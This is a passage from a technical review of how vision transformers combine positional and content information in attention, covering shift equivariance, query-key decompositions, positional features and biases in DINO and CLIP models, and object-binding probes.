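where the rows of $Q$, $K$ and $V$ are the tokens' queries, keys and values. Each entry of $K^\top V$ multiplies one channel of the keys by one channel of the values and sums over all patches. A shift moves both channels together, so the sum doesn't change, while $Q$ moves with the image. The particular version in their model comes from XCiT, a vision transformer in which attention mixes channels instead of patches.

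| XCiT-Small on ImageNet | Accuracy | Consistency, whole-pixel shifts | Consistency, half-pixel shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 82.0% | 91.4% | 89.8% |
| Polyphase sampling | 81.3% | 100% | 94.0% |
| Alias-free | 81.8% | 99.5% | 99.4% |

The alias-free model handles both kinds of shift well and loses almost no accuracy, though it needs more computation. It gains equivariance to very small shifts by giving up the attention weights between patches, which would let each patch attend to similar ones. In its main blocks, each patch's attention output is instead a mixture of that patch's own channels, in proportions that depend on the whole image, and small convolutions move information between neighbors.

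Consistency also describes the whole model's answer, not its individual heads. The unrepaired Base transformer gave the same answer for about 86% of shifted images despite its absolute position embeddings and fixed patches. A model can learn to recognize a cat in many places without having any equivariant heads.

### Measuring whether a single head is a filter

Offset variance measures how much the positional part of a head's score changes when both positions move by the same amount. A value near zero means the head uses position only through the offset between the two positions. Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024) introduced the measure in *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*, a study of language models and small algorithmic tasks.

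Wennberg and Henter (2021), in *The Case for Translation-Invariant Self-Attention in Transformer-Based Language Models*, use a closely related measure that is easy to adapt. For an image head, let $B_{ij} = e_i^\top M e_j$ be the position–position term, let $\bar{B}_\delta$ be its average over all pairs of patches with offset $\delta$, and let $\bar{B}$ be its overall average. Then

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i,j}\left(B_{ij} - \bar{B}_{j-i}\right)^2}{\sum_{i,j}\left(B_{ij} - \bar{B}\right)^2}$$

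is the share of the variation that offsets explain. It equals 1 for a head that uses position only through offsets. On a grid, the offset has to include both rows and columns. If the patches of a 14-column grid are simply numbered row by row, a difference of 13 can mean 13 columns to the right or one row down and one column to the left.

Wennberg and Henter applied this measure to the products of position embeddings in ALBERT, a family of language models. Models trained longer had higher values and performed better. Huang and colleagues report that GPT-2 is approximately offset-invariant too, and conjecture that this happens when the training task is the same at every position. Grammar hardly depends on where a sentence occurs in a document. In photographs, however, sky is usually at the top and the main object is often near the center, so absolute position may be more useful to image models.

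A model can also behave the same way at every position even if none of its heads does. Huang and colleagues construct an induction circuit with two heads in its first layer. One attends to the previous token in the first three quarters of the context and to the token two back after that. The other attends to the token two back in the first quarter and to the previous token after that. The circuit works on inputs up to half the maximum length, wherever they are placed, but fails at full length. Measuring each head's offset variance would reveal the problem, but testing the circuit on short inputs would not.

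Low offset variance doesn't make a head a filter, because a head that attends almost entirely by content can also have it. A second measure has to show whether the weights change with the image. *Improving word mover's distance by leveraging self-attention matrix* (2022) gives a formula for attention variability, which Vig and Belinkov proposed in 2019. In the version for models that attend in both directions, it is

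$$V = \frac{\sum_x \sum_{i,j} \left|A_{ij}(x) - \bar{A}_{ij}\right|}{2\sum_x \sum_{i,j} A_{ij}(x)}$$

where $\bar{A}_{ij}$ is the average weight over all inputs $x$. A head that always attends to the left neighbor scores 0. A head that puts all its attention on one matching patch, which is equally likely to be any of the 196 patches, scores 0.995.

| | Low attention variability | High attention variability |
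|---|---|---|
| Position used only through offsets, or not at all | Convolution-like filter | Equivariant search by content |
| Absolute position used | Fixed attention to a place, such as a corner | Search that depends on location |

Offset variance as defined here covers only the position–position term, so a thorough test would also check the two mixed terms. The measure is also simplest in the first layer, because in later layers the residual stream contains position information that earlier heads have moved and changed, and the original embeddings do not fully describe it.

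### Reaching invariance by subtracting a landmark

Transformers can also become insensitive to shifts by means other than convolution. Santos-Escriche, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Transformers Learn to Represent Symmetries?*, trained small two-layer transformers to classify 3D objects represented as point clouds. The training data contained 16 copies of each object, shifted to different places. The models learned to ignore shifts fairly well, including shifts larger than any in training.

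The researchers considered three explanations. The model could attend to local neighborhoods, as in the construction of Cordonnier and colleagues. It could attend evenly to all points and subtract their average. Or it could choose one point as a landmark and subtract its coordinates from those of every other point. The third works because moving the whole object by $t$ leaves the differences unchanged:

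$$(x_i + t) - (x_1 + t) = x_i - x_1$$

In the examples shown, the first layer's attention concentrated on a single point, often the same one in every moved copy of an object. This pattern fits neither local neighborhoods nor an average. Throughout the test set, the attention output also pointed roughly opposite to the residual stream, as expected if the model subtracts by adding this output to the stream. Models without residual connections can't subtract this way, and they did not achieve both good accuracy and invariance.

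The evidence for the landmark is fairly good in these models, but they differ from image transformers in an important way, because a point's coordinates are its content. Moving the object therefore changes the numbers inside every token, whereas moving a photograph by whole patches changes only where the tokens' content appears. The models also had no position encodings, which are the usual means of attending at a fixed offset, so their failure to learn convolution is weak evidence about models that have them.

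An image transformer with absolute embeddings could conceivably do something similar. A head could attend from every patch to one distinctive patch, such as an animal's eye, and subtract that patch's position vector from each patch's own. If the embeddings varied roughly linearly across the grid, the result would encode each patch's position relative to the eye. Such a head would choose the distinctive patch by content, and re-centered attention maps would show only a blur. Santos-Escriche and colleagues did not study images or use interventions to test whether the mechanism is causal, and left both to future work.

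## Position and content in the attention of trained image models

A model can contain both fixed-offset filters and content searches, and attention maps don't show how much each contributes. In *Bi-Orthogonal Factor Decomposition for Vision Transformers* (2026), Doshi, Fel and colleagues measured these contributions by splitting attention scores into parts from position and parts from content.

The researchers compared two Base-size models with learned absolute position embeddings, a supervised ViT-B/16 and DINOv2-B/14, on 5,000 photographs from ImageNet's validation set. The final number in each model's name is the patch width in pixels, so the models have 196 and 256 patches per image, respectively.

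### Splitting each token

The layers transform and mix patch content and position embeddings, so Doshi and colleagues estimate the positional part of each token from averages over many images. If $x_i(I)$ is the residual stream at patch $i$ on image $I$, they write

$$x_i(I) = \mu + \pi_i + c_i(I), \qquad \mu = \mathbb{E}_{I,i}\left[x_i(I)\right], \qquad \pi_i = \mathbb{E}_{I}\left[x_i(I)\right] - \mu$$

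The global mean $\mu$ is the same for every patch and image. The position mean $\pi_i$ is the average over patches at place $i$, minus $\mu$. The content remainder $c_i(I)$ is what is left of a patch's vector after subtracting both. For example, if one entry of the vector averages 10 over all patches and 14 in the top-left corner, its position mean there is 14 − 10 = 4. If the entry is 5 in that corner of a particular photograph, its content remainder is 5 − 10 − 4 = −9.

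"Position" here covers anything predictable from a patch's location. Photographs often have sky at the top, so the position means for the top row include some typical sky. The content remainder covers anything that varies between images, including properties of the whole picture, such as a dark exposure, and combinations of content and position, such as "beak in column 5".

As a check, the researchers trained linear probes to identify each patch's place in the grid. Probes on the full vectors were almost perfect in the early layers, while probes on the content remainder performed at chance. The subtraction almost guarantees the second result, because the content remainder averages zero at every place, and a logistic-regression probe then fits best by ignoring its input. Position could still affect the remainder in ways this probe can't detect, for example by making it more variable near the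 center.

### Splitting each head

The second step applies a singular value decomposition to the head's query-key matrix, which rewrites it as a sum of simple pieces called modes:

$$W_Q^\top W_K = \sum_{k=1}^{64} \sigma_k\, u_k v_k^\top, \qquad x_i^\top W_Q^\top W_K\, x_j = \sum_{k=1}^{64} \sigma_k\,(u_k \cdot x_i)(v_k \cdot x_j)$$

Each mode has a query direction $u_k$, a key direction $v_k$ and a strength $\sigma_k$. It raises the score when the query token points along $u_k$ and the key token points along $v_k$. One mode might link patches that show an eye to patches that show the rest of the head. There are 64 modes because the attention head's query and key vectors each have 64 entries.

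Substituting the three parts of each token gives nine combinations per mode. The energy of a combination is the squared size of its contribution to the scores:

$$E_k^{ab} = \sum_{i,j} \left[\sigma_k\,(u_k \cdot a_i)(v_k \cdot b_j)\right]^2$$

where $a$ and $b$ each stand for the global mean, the position mean or the content remainder. Doshi and colleagues average the two directions of each mixed pair, which leaves six combinations. This makes the results simpler, but it hides whether a patch with certain content attends to a place or a patch at a certain place attends to content.

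### Mostly content, with more position in DINOv2

In both models, most of the energy came from the content–content and content–position pairs, especially in the deeper layers. DINOv2 had more content–position energy than the supervised model in every layer. The paper plots these shares without stating percentages, so their ranking is more reliable than exact figures read from the plots.

Doshi and colleagues conclude that attention operates primarily through content. But their content-based total includes the content–position pair, which also depends on position. For example, a head in which sky patches attend to the top row would add to this total. The result is good evidence that purely positional scores are a minority, but weaker evidence that position matters little.

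DINOv2 also spread its energy over more modes than the supervised model did. Its stable rank, $\sum_k \sigma_k^2 / \max_k \sigma_k^2$, was substantially higher throughout the network. Four modes with strengths 4, 1, 1 and 1 have a stable rank of about 1.2, while four equally strong modes have a stable rank of 4.

The researchers report three kinds of attention head, distinguished by whether content–content, content–position or position–position interactions dominate. Individual modes within a head specialize in the same way. In DINOv2, some content–content modes link an ear to a snout, and content–position modes pick out object parts depending on where they are. Position–position modes show left-to-right sweeps, top-to-bottom gradients and waves.

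The waves may be pieces of fixed-offset heads. In one dimension,

$$\cos\theta(j - i - \delta) = \cos\theta j\,\cos\theta(i+\delta) + \sin\theta j\,\sin\theta(i+\delta)$$

The left side peaks where the key $j$ is $\delta$ steps from the query $i$. The right side is a sum of two products, each with one factor for the query's position and one for the key's, which is the form of two position–position modes. Several such pairs with different frequencies could make a head attend one patch to the left. Doshi and colleagues did not check whether the heads with these modes attend at fixed offsets.

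The evidence for specialization depends on how the researchers scaled the energies. According to the paper, they made the energies for each kind of pair sum to one across the modes of a head. A mode can then look positional because it holds much of the head's small amount of positional energy, even if most of its own energy comes from content. This scaling would also give every head the same total for each of the six kinds of pair, so the researchers must have used another scaling, which the paper doesn't specify, to sort the heads into three kinds.

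The position means also differed between the models. When projected onto their three main directions of variation, DINOv2's position means formed a roughly flat sheet that kept the layout of the grid in every layer, while the supervised model's collapsed nearly to a line by layer 5. The content remainder changed more between early and late layers in DINOv2 than in the supervised model. Doshi and colleagues suggest that keeping a map of the image while updating the content helps DINOv2 recognize whole shapes. This is plausible, but the two models also differ in training data and patch size, and no experiment tested whether disturbing the map worsens shape recognition.

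### Similar and dissimilar patches

In *Dissecting Query-Key Interaction in Vision Transformers*, Pan, Philip and colleagues (2024) applied singular value decomposition to vision transformers and asked whether tokens attend to similar tokens. In many models, especially those trained to classify, early layers attended more to similar tokens and late layers increasingly to dissimilar ones. Pan and colleagues interpret attention to similar tokens as grouping, which joins patches of the same object or surface, and attention to dissimilar tokens as contextualization, which brings in information from different parts of the scene.

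If the two directions of a mode, $u_k$ and $v_k$, are the same, the mode raises the attention score between tokens that share a feature. If they are perpendicular, it links two different features, and if they are opposite, it lowers the score between similar tokens. Doshi and colleagues measured the alignment of the two directions as $\cos(u_k, v_k)\,\sigma_k$ and found the same general trend, from aligned modes in early layers to nearly perpendicular ones in late layers.

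The paper is less clear about how the two models differ. Its main text describes the supervised model's modes as nearly symmetric, but a figure caption describes many of them as pointing in opposite directions. The change with depth is therefore better supported than the contrast between training methods.

Attention by content can therefore mean attending to similar patches or linking different ones, and the second seems to become more common with depth. Low alignment between query and key directions does not rule out matching, though. The induction head in the Redwood team's language models matched tokens by identity, but its query and key directions would look unrelated because the previous-token head stored its copy of the previous token in a different subspace.

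### What the softmax removes

Doshi and colleagues measured energy on the raw scores, before the softmax. Adding a constant to all of one query's scores does not change the softmax's output. For example, scores of 10, 10 and 12 give the same attention weights as scores of 0, 0 and 2. Their sums of squares are 344 and 4, so nearly all of the energy in the first case has no effect on attention.

For a given query, any term with the global mean on the key side is the same for every patch, because all patches share that mean. It can affect how attention divides between the patches and special tokens such as the class token, but not which patch gets the most attention.

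Part of the content energy has the same problem. If a photograph is dark, every patch's content remainder includes the darkness, and this shared part adds equally to the scores of all keys, which leaves the attention weights unchanged. The position means can't be inflated like this because they average zero across the grid by definition. Raw energy therefore overstates content relative to position on the key side, by an unknown amount. Subtracting each image's average key before calculating the energy would fix this. The ranking may well stay the same after this correction, but that needs to be checked.

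Even a corrected energy would not show whether changing one component moves the attention. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) tests this in language models. In one task, the prompt lists nine items and their boxes, such as "the jam is in box Z", then asks where one item is. A head can find the right box by the item's place in the list or by the word "jam", which roughly correspond to position and content.

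To isolate place in the list, the researchers multiplied queries by the keys of boxes at the matching place and averaged the products. They then subtracted the same average for boxes at other places. A singular value decomposition of the difference gave the directions that carry this information. Place in the list usually occupied two or three dimensions, and word identity nine or ten.

They then swapped one component between the keys of the correct box and another box. Swapping either component moved some of the attention to the other box, and swapping both moved most of it. Swapping random components of the same size had almost no effect. A similar experiment on image patches would swap the positional parts of two keys and leave their content in place. This would test whether a head attends by position much more directly than measuring position's share of the energy does.

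### Position as a small set of stored features

Mannes and colleagues intervened on position in the residual stream. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the vectors entering the third layer of four models with absolute position embeddings. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites each vector as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary, which here had 3,840 features, with 64 active per token.

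Only 18 to 24 of these features had clear positional patterns. A supervised ViT-B had 20, ten for rows and ten for columns. In each group, nine features each covered a band of one or two adjacent rows or columns, and together the bands covered the grid in order. The same bands were active on a photograph of cockatoos and one of a volcano, and they stayed in place when the researchers shuffled the patches. Removing the row features from the supervised model reduced a probe's $R^2$ for the row from 0.99 to about 0.51, but hardly changed its $R^2$ for the column.

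To test whether classification depends on these features, the researchers exchanged their values between patches while leaving the rest of each vector unchanged. Exchanging them between two images at the same place changes where the values came from but not the position they encode. Exchanging them between places in one image scrambles the position. These are the results for the supervised model:

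| Change to the 20 positional features | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 81.2% |
| Values from the same place in another image | 80.8% |
| Values from another place in the same image | 56.0% |
| Set to zero | 61.5% |
| Control: other, equally active features set to zero | 76.6% |

The same-place exchange is an especially good control because it makes the same kind of edit without changing the encoded position. The two exchanges differed by 24.8 points in this classifier, and by 24.2 and 31.4 points in two others. For one photograph, scrambling the positions changed the model's answer from a coffee pot to a water jug.

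The 20 features don't contain all of the model's information about position. When only these features were set to zero, a probe could still identify a patch's exact place 57–93% of the time, depending on the model. But most of the grid-like structure disappeared, and nearby patches no longer had especially similar vectors. When the original position embeddings are shuffled, a probe can still find every patch's place almost perfectly, but neighbors are no longer similar and the model's accuracy collapses. So the model needs position embeddings that reflect the grid, beyond a unique label for each patch.

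### Position as a repeated computation

Mannes and colleagues found no comparable features in rotary models, where even the most selective features were much weaker. The autoencoder also distorted these models too much to be reliable, so the researchers switched off the rotations directly, separately for rows and columns.

Switching off all the row rotations reduced a row probe's accuracy to about chance in the fifth layer, while the column probe stayed within about 7 points of its original accuracy. Switching off the column rotations instead lowered the column probe's accuracy far more than the row probe's. Both types of model therefore represent rows and columns separately, but absolute-embedding models do so in stored features and rotary models do so in the operation that compares patches.

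This difference affects whether spatial structure returns after position is removed. When the researchers removed the positional features from the absolute models, the structure did not return in later layers. They also switched off the rotary models' rotations in the first six layers and restored them afterward. By the last layer, the four rotary models had recovered 50–71% of the structure they lose when all rotations are off.

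The models relied on rotations at different stages. DINOv3 reached 85% of its normal structure with rotations only in the first six layers, and 50% with them only in the last six. A supervised rotary model showed the opposite pattern, reaching 48% with only the early rotations and 71% with only the late ones.

The earlier probe results suggested that rotary models get absolute position from the image border. The class token and DINOv3's register tokens, which serve as extra working space, could also supply it because they receive no rotation. To test this, Mannes and colleagues blocked all attention from patches to these tokens. Probes still identified the row or column of border patches 72–91% of the time. The special tokens contribute, especially in DINOv3, where blocking them removed about four-fifths of the early spatial structure, but the advantage at the border remained in every model.

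One of the models has both position embeddings and rotations. The embeddings supply the early spatial structure, and the rotations supply the late structure. Removing the rotations slightly improved a fifth-layer probe's accuracy at identifying exact positions, from 85.1% to 88.6%, but reduced the model's ImageNet accuracy from 80.5% to 37.4%. The position information was still there, but the model's attention had learned to use it through the rotations.

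The energy measurements of Doshi and colleagues don't cover models with rotary position embeddings. A rotary head in effect has a different query-key matrix for every offset between positions, so a single decomposition of $W_Q^\top W_K$ would miss the rotations.

### A small share of energy and a large effect

Purely positional scores carry little energy, yet scrambling 20 positional features makes the model fail on a quarter of the images. Both can be true for several reasons.

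Energy adds up squared scores over all patches, while the softmax responds strongly to the highest scores. Suppose a head has 196 keys. Content adds 1 to the scores of half of them and subtracts 1 from the other half, and position adds 6 to the left neighbor's score and nothing to the rest. The squared contributions are 196 for content and 36 for position, so position has about 16% of the energy. But the left neighbor receives 79% of the attention if content raises its score and 33% if content lowers it. Without the positional term, no patch would receive even 1%. This example is artificial, but a fixed-offset head does concentrate its positional score on one patch.

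The interventions also affect much more than attention scores. The positional features are in the residual stream, where value matrices and feed-forward networks can also use them. In the supervised model, copying the output of the first feed-forward network from a normal run into a run with shuffled patches restored 80–83% of the spatial structure lost in the final layer. That network therefore contributes much of the model's spatial organization, and query-key energy does not measure this contribution.

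Depth also matters. In the supervised model, a probe's accuracy at finding a patch's exact position fell from 100% at the input to the third layer to 8% at the input to the last. Mannes and colleagues scrambled position early, when it was still strong. If the early heads then combine the wrong neighbors, the later layers receive damaged descriptions of objects. Attention in the later layers may depend almost entirely on content, but earlier attention by position partly produces that content.

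Finally, scrambling the position features hurt the supervised model more than removing them. Setting them to zero lowered the supervised model's score by 15 points more than its control, and scrambling them lowered it by 25 points more. Even the smaller figure measures how much this trained model depends on position, not how much the task requires it. The models that Nguyen and colleagues trained from the start without position embeddings lost less than 2 points.

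### Positional bias in the output

Information about position can also remain in a model's final features, where it may interfere with content. *What DINO saw* measures this on microscope images of materials, most of which have no natural top, bottom or center. For each image, the researchers trained a linear probe on about 2.5% of the patches to predict horizontal and vertical position, then tested it on the other patches. They scored the predictions by $R^2$, where 1 is perfect, 0 is no better than guessing the average position, and a negative value is worse than guessing the average.

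| Model | Position encoding | $R^2$ on microscope images |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv3, Small+ | Rotary | 0.97 |
| DINOv2, Small | Learned absolute | 0.86 |
| MAE, Base | Learned absolute | 0.79 |
| DINO, Base | Learned absolute | 0.71 |
| CLIP, Base | Learned absolute | 0.12 |
| Supervised, Base | Learned absolute | 0.07 |

In DINOv2, some channels were almost pure ramps, with values that changed steadily from one side or corner of the image to the other, whatever the image showed. The self-supervised models had the strongest positional bias, which fits the other evidence that DINO models preserve more positional information than classifiers do. But supervision doesn't always remove this information. In one of the classifiers that Mannes and colleagues tested, a probe on the input to the last layer still identified a patch's exact position 91% of the time.

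DINOv3's score is surprising because its rotary encoding was apparently meant to keep position out of the features. A small experiment shows how position can still get in. The researchers trained a single attention layer to output each token's coordinates from a fixed random input, and it succeeded with both absolute and rotary embeddings. This agrees with Mannes and colleagues' finding that rotary models can recover absolute position.

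The layer failed with no position encoding, and also with ALiBi, which subtracts a penalty from each attention score in proportion to the distance between the two tokens:

$$s_{ij} = q_i \cdot k_j - m\, d(i,j)$$

Here $m$ sets the strength of the penalty. ALiBi encodes how far away a patch is, but not in which direction. The researchers therefore replaced the position encodings of DINOv2 and DINOv3 with ALiBi and trained the new models to reproduce the original features. They measured distance as if the image wrapped around, so the models had no border as a landmark. They also set the four most positional channels of the features to zero during training. The scores fell from 0.86 to −0.06 for DINOv2 and from 0.97 to −0.31 for DINOv3.

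The channels alone don't explain the improvement, because zeroing the same four in the original DINOv2 reduced its score only to 0.84. A DINOv2 model retrained in the same way with sine and cosine embeddings also recovered the bias.

The next test was whether the bias affects a practical task. The researchers trained a linear classifier on each model's features to label every region of photographs from VOC12, a standard segmentation dataset. They then moved each test image sideways or vertically with wraparound, called a roll, and moved the features back before applying the classifier. The scores are the average overlap between predicted and correct regions, where 1 is perfect:

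| Model | Original image | Rolled | Flipped upside down | Rotated 90° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 0.762 | 0.760 | 0.476 | 0.456 |
| DINOv2 retrained with ALiBi | 0.769 | 0.769 | 0.499 | 0.445 |
| DINOv2 retrained with no encoding | 0.757 | 0.757 | 0.482 | 0.436 |

The roll hardly affected DINOv2, even though its features contain so much positional information. The researchers suggest that a classifier trained on enough images learns to ignore the positional channels. The ALiBi model's results didn't change to three decimal places, but its advantage is too small to matter here. Rotating the images harmed all three models much more, and removing positional bias helped little.

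The model with no position encoding can't attend by position, yet it performed almost as well as DINOv2. This is good evidence that attention by content is enough for much of this task. However, the model was trained to match the original DINOv2's features, so it didn't have to discover them. It also had difficulty with patches that look identical but belong to different things, such as a cat's white shoulder against a white background.

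The bias does more harm when labels are scarce, because a classifier with little data can easily learn to identify a material by its position in the image. In another experiment, the researchers trained classifiers on a few scribbled labels in five microscope images of a nickel alloy, then tested them on 17 others. With the fewest labels, the overlap was 0.57 using ALiBi features and 0.29 using DINOv2's. With more labels, the best scores were 0.75 and 0.69, respectively.

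### Removing the bias from DINOv3

Positional bias also causes false matches between images. In *INSID3*, Cuttano, Trivigno and colleagues (2026) used DINOv3 to find an object in a new image from one labeled example. They noticed that a patch on the left of the example often matched patches on the left of the new image, even when those patches showed only empty background.

Their correction needs no training. They give the model an image of pure noise, so that the features contain little except position. A singular value decomposition of these features provides the main directions in which they vary, and the researchers collect the top 500 as the columns of a matrix $B$. They then remove these directions from the features $F$ of real images:

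$$\tilde{F} = F\left(I - B B^\top\right)$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. The researchers use the corrected features to compare two images. To group patches within one image they keep the original features, because position is useful there.

They tested the correction on SPair-71k, a dataset of image pairs with marked points, such as the same ear on two different animals. For each point in the first image, the model selects the most similar patch in the second. The table shows how often this patch was within a normalized distance of 0.20 from the correct point:

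| Model | Original features | Corrected features |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 66.8% | 67.1% |
| DINOv3, Small | 59.8% | 62.6% |
| DINOv3, Base | 59.8% | 66.4% |
| DINOv3, Large | 66.4% | 68.6% |

The correction also raised the segmentation score on COCO, a dataset of everyday scenes, from 54.5% to 57.6%. Averaging the features over 12 flipped or distorted copies of each image reached 56.5%, but required 12 runs of the model. The gain from the correction shows that position was interfering with comparisons of content. However, the method discards 500 of the 1,024 dimensions in the Large model's vectors, and some of those may just be unimportant for matching rather than positional.

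Cuttano and colleagues found only a weak positional bias in DINOv2, while the linear probes showed a strong one. This is probably because a probe can detect position in a few channels even if they make up a small part of the vector, whereas a similarity score depends on how large the values in those channels are. In DINOv3, the positional values seem large enough to affect the match when a patch has little distinctive content.

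The cause of DINOv3's stronger bias is still uncertain. Cuttano and colleagues suspect a part of its training called Gram anchoring, which keeps the pattern of similarities between patches stable, and they suggest the rotary encoding may also contribute. Separating their effects would require training models that differ in only one of the two.

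## What content-driven heads collect, and how training changes it

Heads that select their sources by content could still collect different things. In a photograph of two dogs on a lawn, one head might link the patches of a single dog and leave out the other dog. Another might link the patches of both dogs together. A third might pass evidence for the label "dog" to the class token without linking patches to each other.

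"Semantic aggregator" describes some late heads in CLIP quite well, but not content-driven heads in general. Much of the grouping that researchers have measured is between nearby patches, and some heads attend to empty background that seems to serve as storage.

### Patches of one object

Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025), in *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, tested whether a model's residual stream encodes which patches belong together. Their main probe takes the vectors $x$ and $y$ of two patches from the same image and estimates the probability that both show the same object:

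$$P(\text{same object}) = \sigma\left(x^\top W y + b\right)$$

Here $W$ is a learned symmetric matrix, $b$ is a learned number, and $\sigma$ maps the score into the range from 0 to 1. An attention score has the same form, so a head could in principle read this information directly. A linear probe, which adds a separate score for each patch, did clearly worse, as expected, because such a sum can't express whether two patches match.

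The researchers used ADE20K, a dataset of scenes with outlined objects. Most pairs of patches come from different objects, so always answering "different" is right 72.6% of the time. A threshold on the distance between the two vectors reached 77.2%. The probe did much better than this on DINOv2, but not on MAE:

| Model | Best accuracy | Gain over always answering "different" | Depth of best layer (0 = first, 1 = last) |
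|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, Large | 90.2% | 17.6 points | 0.78 |
| DINOv2, Base | 87.5% | 14.9 points | 0.82 |
| Supervised, Large | 84.2% | 11.6 points | 0.39 |
| CLIP, Large | 82.9% | 10.3 points | 0.65 |
| MAE, Large | 76.3% | 3.7 points | 0.13 |

Recognizing categories doesn't fully explain the result for DINOv2. A probe that first assigned each patch to a category and then compared the categories did worse than the pairwise probe. The researchers also gave DINOv2-Large a picture of two identical red cars, a red car of another make and a red boat. The probe got better at separating the individual objects up to the middle layers, then increasingly grouped all the red cars together in later layers.

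A model needs position information to tell identical cars apart. Li and colleagues prove that two identical patches with identical position embeddings get identical outputs from an attention layer. So even a head that collects the patches of one object can't always rely on content alone. In DINOv2-Large, a probe for patch coordinates became noticeably less accurate at layer 21, which may be why the later layers confuse the cars.

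None of this shows that attention heads use the information. The researchers compared the probe's scores at one layer with the attention weights in the next, on a picture of two identical cars and a boat. The correlations in the middle layers were 0.16 and 0.20, so the scores account for only about 3–4% of the variation in attention. The researchers conclude that the signal actively guides attention, but this evidence doesn't support such a strong claim. Patches of one object also tend to be close together and look alike, and either could produce a small correlation.

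At layer 18, they then took the part of each patch's vector that the probe reads and shuffled it among the patches of the image. They trained new segmentation classifiers on the result. The overlap with the correct regions fell from 44.1% to 39.2% for categories and from 35.1% to 28.2% for individual objects. DINO's training loss also rose, from 0.618 to 0.675. When they instead gave every patch the average for its object, the score for individual objects rose to 37.0%, though this edit used the correct outlines.

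We would expect the larger drop for individual objects if this part of the vector encodes object membership. But the experiment lacks a control that shuffles an unrelated part of the same size, and that shuffle might also lower performance a lot. Li and colleagues say they do not establish a causal relationship between object binding and performance on these tasks.

### Nearby patches and patches of one category

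Two patches from the same object are usually close together, so a probe can score well just by answering "same" for neighboring patches. In *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon*, Singal (2026) used the same kind of probe to measure how its answer changes with distance. Singal trained it on equal numbers of same-object and different-object pairs so that always answering "different" would no longer work.

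On the COCO dataset, DINOv3's average probability for two patches of the same object fell from 0.69 for the nearest pairs to 0.44 for pairs more than 15 patches apart. An exponential curve fits the decline well:

$$P(\text{same object} \mid d) = a\,e^{-d/\lambda} + c$$

where $d$ is the distance in patches, $a$ is the strength of the local link, $\lambda$ is about 5.5 and $c$ is about 0.43. The local part therefore shrinks by almost two-thirds every 5.5 patches, until only the floor $c$ remains.

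On ADE20K, the curves for small and large objects were nearly the same. The probe still did worse on large objects, because they contain more distant pairs. It linked 97.5% of pairs in objects of 2–4 patches, but 61.6% in objects of at least 64 patches.

The decline itself is unsurprising, since neighboring patches look alike, and Singal doesn't treat it as a new mechanism. The floor is more interesting because it seems to depend on object category. The probe was worse at separating two objects of the same category than two of different categories. On ADE20K, this gap was 13.5 points in DINOv2 and 12.5 in DINOv3. A classifier that used only the cosine similarity between patches had gaps of 4.8 and 6.0 points, so the probe's confusion of similar objects goes well beyond what patch similarity alone would produce. On COCO, the probe's gap was 10.5 points overall and 27.8 points for objects smaller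 than 24 patches.

These results support both a local and a semantic reading of object binding. At short range, the model links patches that lie close together on one object. At long range, the remaining signal reflects whether two patches show the same kind of object more than whether they show the same object. An attention head that used this signal would link a dog's ear strongly to the dog's head and weakly to its distant tail, but might also link the ear to another dog in the image.

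The link between the floor and category is tentative. The distance curves cover only pairs from the same object, and the floor of 0.43 would be more informative if compared with the probability for pairs from different objects at the same distance. The other evidence for the link is that the floor and the category gap rise and fall together across layers, but Singal measured only four layers in each model.

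The two studies' results also differ on where grouping by category is strongest. In Li and colleagues' picture of red cars, it increased toward the end of DINOv2. In Singal's measurements, DINOv2's category gap peaked halfway through the network and fell to 4.0 points at the last layer. Neither result is conclusive, because Li and colleagues used only one picture, and Singal used a whole dataset but few layers.

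CLIP showed the same decline and floor as DINOv3. MAE did not, because the probe could barely detect object membership in it. The probe ranked a same-object pair above a different-object pair 54% of the time, where chance is 50%. Singal tested only one layer of MAE, but Li and colleagues searched every layer and also found little object information. MAE heads may still group patches by texture or color, but there is little sign that they could group them by object.

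### Evidence for a label at the class token

CLIP is a convenient model for studying labels because it places images and text in the same vector space. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, used this to describe individual heads in words. CLIP's image vector comes from the class token, whose residual stream is a sum of what each component wrote to it. Apart from normalization, patch $i$ contributes

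$$c_{i,l,h} = P\,\alpha_i^{l,h}\, W_{OV}^{l,h}\, z_i^{l-1}$$

through head $h$ in layer $l$. Here $z_i^{l-1}$ is the patch's vector before the layer, $W_{OV}$ is the head's output-value matrix, $\alpha_i$ is the class token's attention to the patch, and $P$ maps the result into the space shared with text. Adding these terms over all patches gives the head's direct contribution to the image vector.

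Most of the direct contributions came from the last four attention layers. Replacing the direct contributions of all earlier attention layers with averages hardly changed accuracy, and doing the same for all the feed-forward networks lowered it by 1–3 points. The earlier components still matter because they produce the vectors that the late heads take as input.

The researchers' algorithm, TEXTSPAN, starts with 3,498 short descriptions. It picks the one whose direction explains the most variation in a head's output across images, removes that direction, and repeats. For one head in CLIP's Large model, the top descriptions were of shapes, such as an oval. For other heads, they were of colors, textures, numbers of objects, or places such as a subway station. The model reached 72.8% accuracy on ImageNet after the researchers kept only 60 text directions per head and replaced everything outside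 the last four attention layers with its average, compared with 75.3% for the full model.

So the heads that write to the class token collect information about more than object categories. Not every head has a single role, however. Gandelsman and colleagues found many heads with mixed descriptions, and suggest that some may have a clear role only in combination with others.

Adding the contributions by patch instead of by head shows where in the image the evidence for a label comes from. The patches that contributed most to a class label had an average overlap of 54.5% with the object's outline, compared with 43.8% for raw attention. The output-value circuit therefore matters here as well as the attention weights.

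Later work has extended these head descriptions. *Quantifying and Enabling the Interpretability of CLIP-like Models* (2024) applies TEXTSPAN to six models and reports that the larger ones are generally easier to interpret. *DeAR* (2026) measures how widely a head's descriptions spread over different properties, and uses this to separate heads that specialize in shape, texture or color from generalists. Both depend on the list of candidate descriptions, so a head that responds to something missing from the list will get the closest description available.

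### Checking the names with interventions

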